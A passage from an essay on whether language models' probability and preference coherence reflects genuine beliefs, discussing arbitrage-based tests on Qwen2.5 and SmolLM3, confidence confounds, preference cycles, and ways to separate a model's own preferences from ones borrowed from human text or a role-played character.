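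This helps explain why the larger models in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* seemed more coherent. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 answered questions in several formats, and the main measure was the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers within one format. The median was 2.4 cents per dollar staked for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and practically zero for those with 3 and 7 billion.

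A later check measured how far each model's probabilities were from an even chance, on a scale from 0 (always 50 percent) to 1 (always certain). The smallest model scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while the largest scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question. So part of the apparent gain in coherence came from more extreme answers. This high confidence across question types may be specific to the Qwen family, since SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, was much more confident about real facts than invented ones, as it should be.

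The median also hid large failures. The 7-billion-parameter model was nearly coherent about capital cities, but its median violation on mountain heights and river lengths was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. These figures come from bets on negations and on different wordings of the same claim, which reveal when a model is certain of contradictory things.

Training can also make a model more coherent without making it more accurate. In another of the paper's experiments, a small model learned to avoid guaranteed losses while also learning some facts. In two of four runs, its coherence improved but its answers to simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. These models either assigned every claim a probability of about 50 percent or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts kept eight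 of ten later runs stable. The paper has had no outside peer review, and all its models are small, but the arithmetic behind the problem holds for models of any size.

Something similar can affect preferences. Suppose a model picks the higher-ranked of any two goods with probability p. If researchers ask once about each pair among three goods, then

> chance of a cycle = p × (1 − p)

If a model picks the higher-ranked option in each pair 70 percent of the time, 21 percent of triples form a cycle. If it does so 99 percent of the time, only about 1 percent do, though the ranking is the same. Part of the decline in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in more capable models could therefore come from models following their rankings more consistently. But they asked most questions about ten times, which makes accidental cycles less common.

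The best defense of coherence scores is that researchers can combine them with other measures. Andrews and Sarkar found that among their 15 models, most of them much larger, the more coherent ones also tended to make more accurate forecasts (rank correlation 0.91). Confidence alone wouldn't produce this correlation, because their accuracy measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Preferences have no correct answers, but researchers can test whether a model's choices respond to things that should matter, such as the size of a bottle or the length of a noise.

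### Order borrowed from people

A model could also pass those tests by reproducing the order in human text, where people value bigger bottles more than smaller ones and find long noises worse than short ones.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives an example of how this can produce order within each context but not across contexts. Half of a model's training text comes from an author who always asserts a claim and half from one who always denies it, and the two write mostly in different styles. If the first author wrote 80 percent of the text in one style and 20 percent in the other, a perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 80 percent in the first style and 20 percent in the second. Both are correct predictions of the next words, but they contradict each other if treated as the model's own beliefs. A bettor could then buy a bet on the claim at 20 cents in the second style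 and sell it at 80 cents in the first.

The order might also come from a character the model is playing. If the prompt describes a wine lover, the model should rank the rare wine first, as an actor playing a wine lover would. That ranking is evidence about the character and how well the model plays it.

As with prices, researchers can compare the model's own choices with its predictions of a typical shopper's. If the two always match, the choices are not evidence of a separate preference. If they reliably differ in some cases, copying the typical shopper can't explain the difference. The model might still be copying a less typical shopper, so researchers should also change the character, the style and the language. If a ranking reverses when the character changes, it probably belongs to the character. It is more likely to belong to the model if it stays the same through all these changes.

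For more direct evidence, researchers could look for an internal state in the model that tracks what shoppers like and alter it. If this changes both the model's predictions about shoppers and its own choices, the choices probably depend on the predictions. If only the predictions change, something else must be guiding the choices.

A borrowed preference can still be real, however. People get many of their tastes from others, and the MIT students learned which wine was better from descriptions based on a wine magazine. A student who believes the magazine and from then on picks the rare wine whenever she can has a preference. The same could be true of a model that learned its ranking from human text, but only if it uses that ranking to make its own choices and not just to predict other people's.
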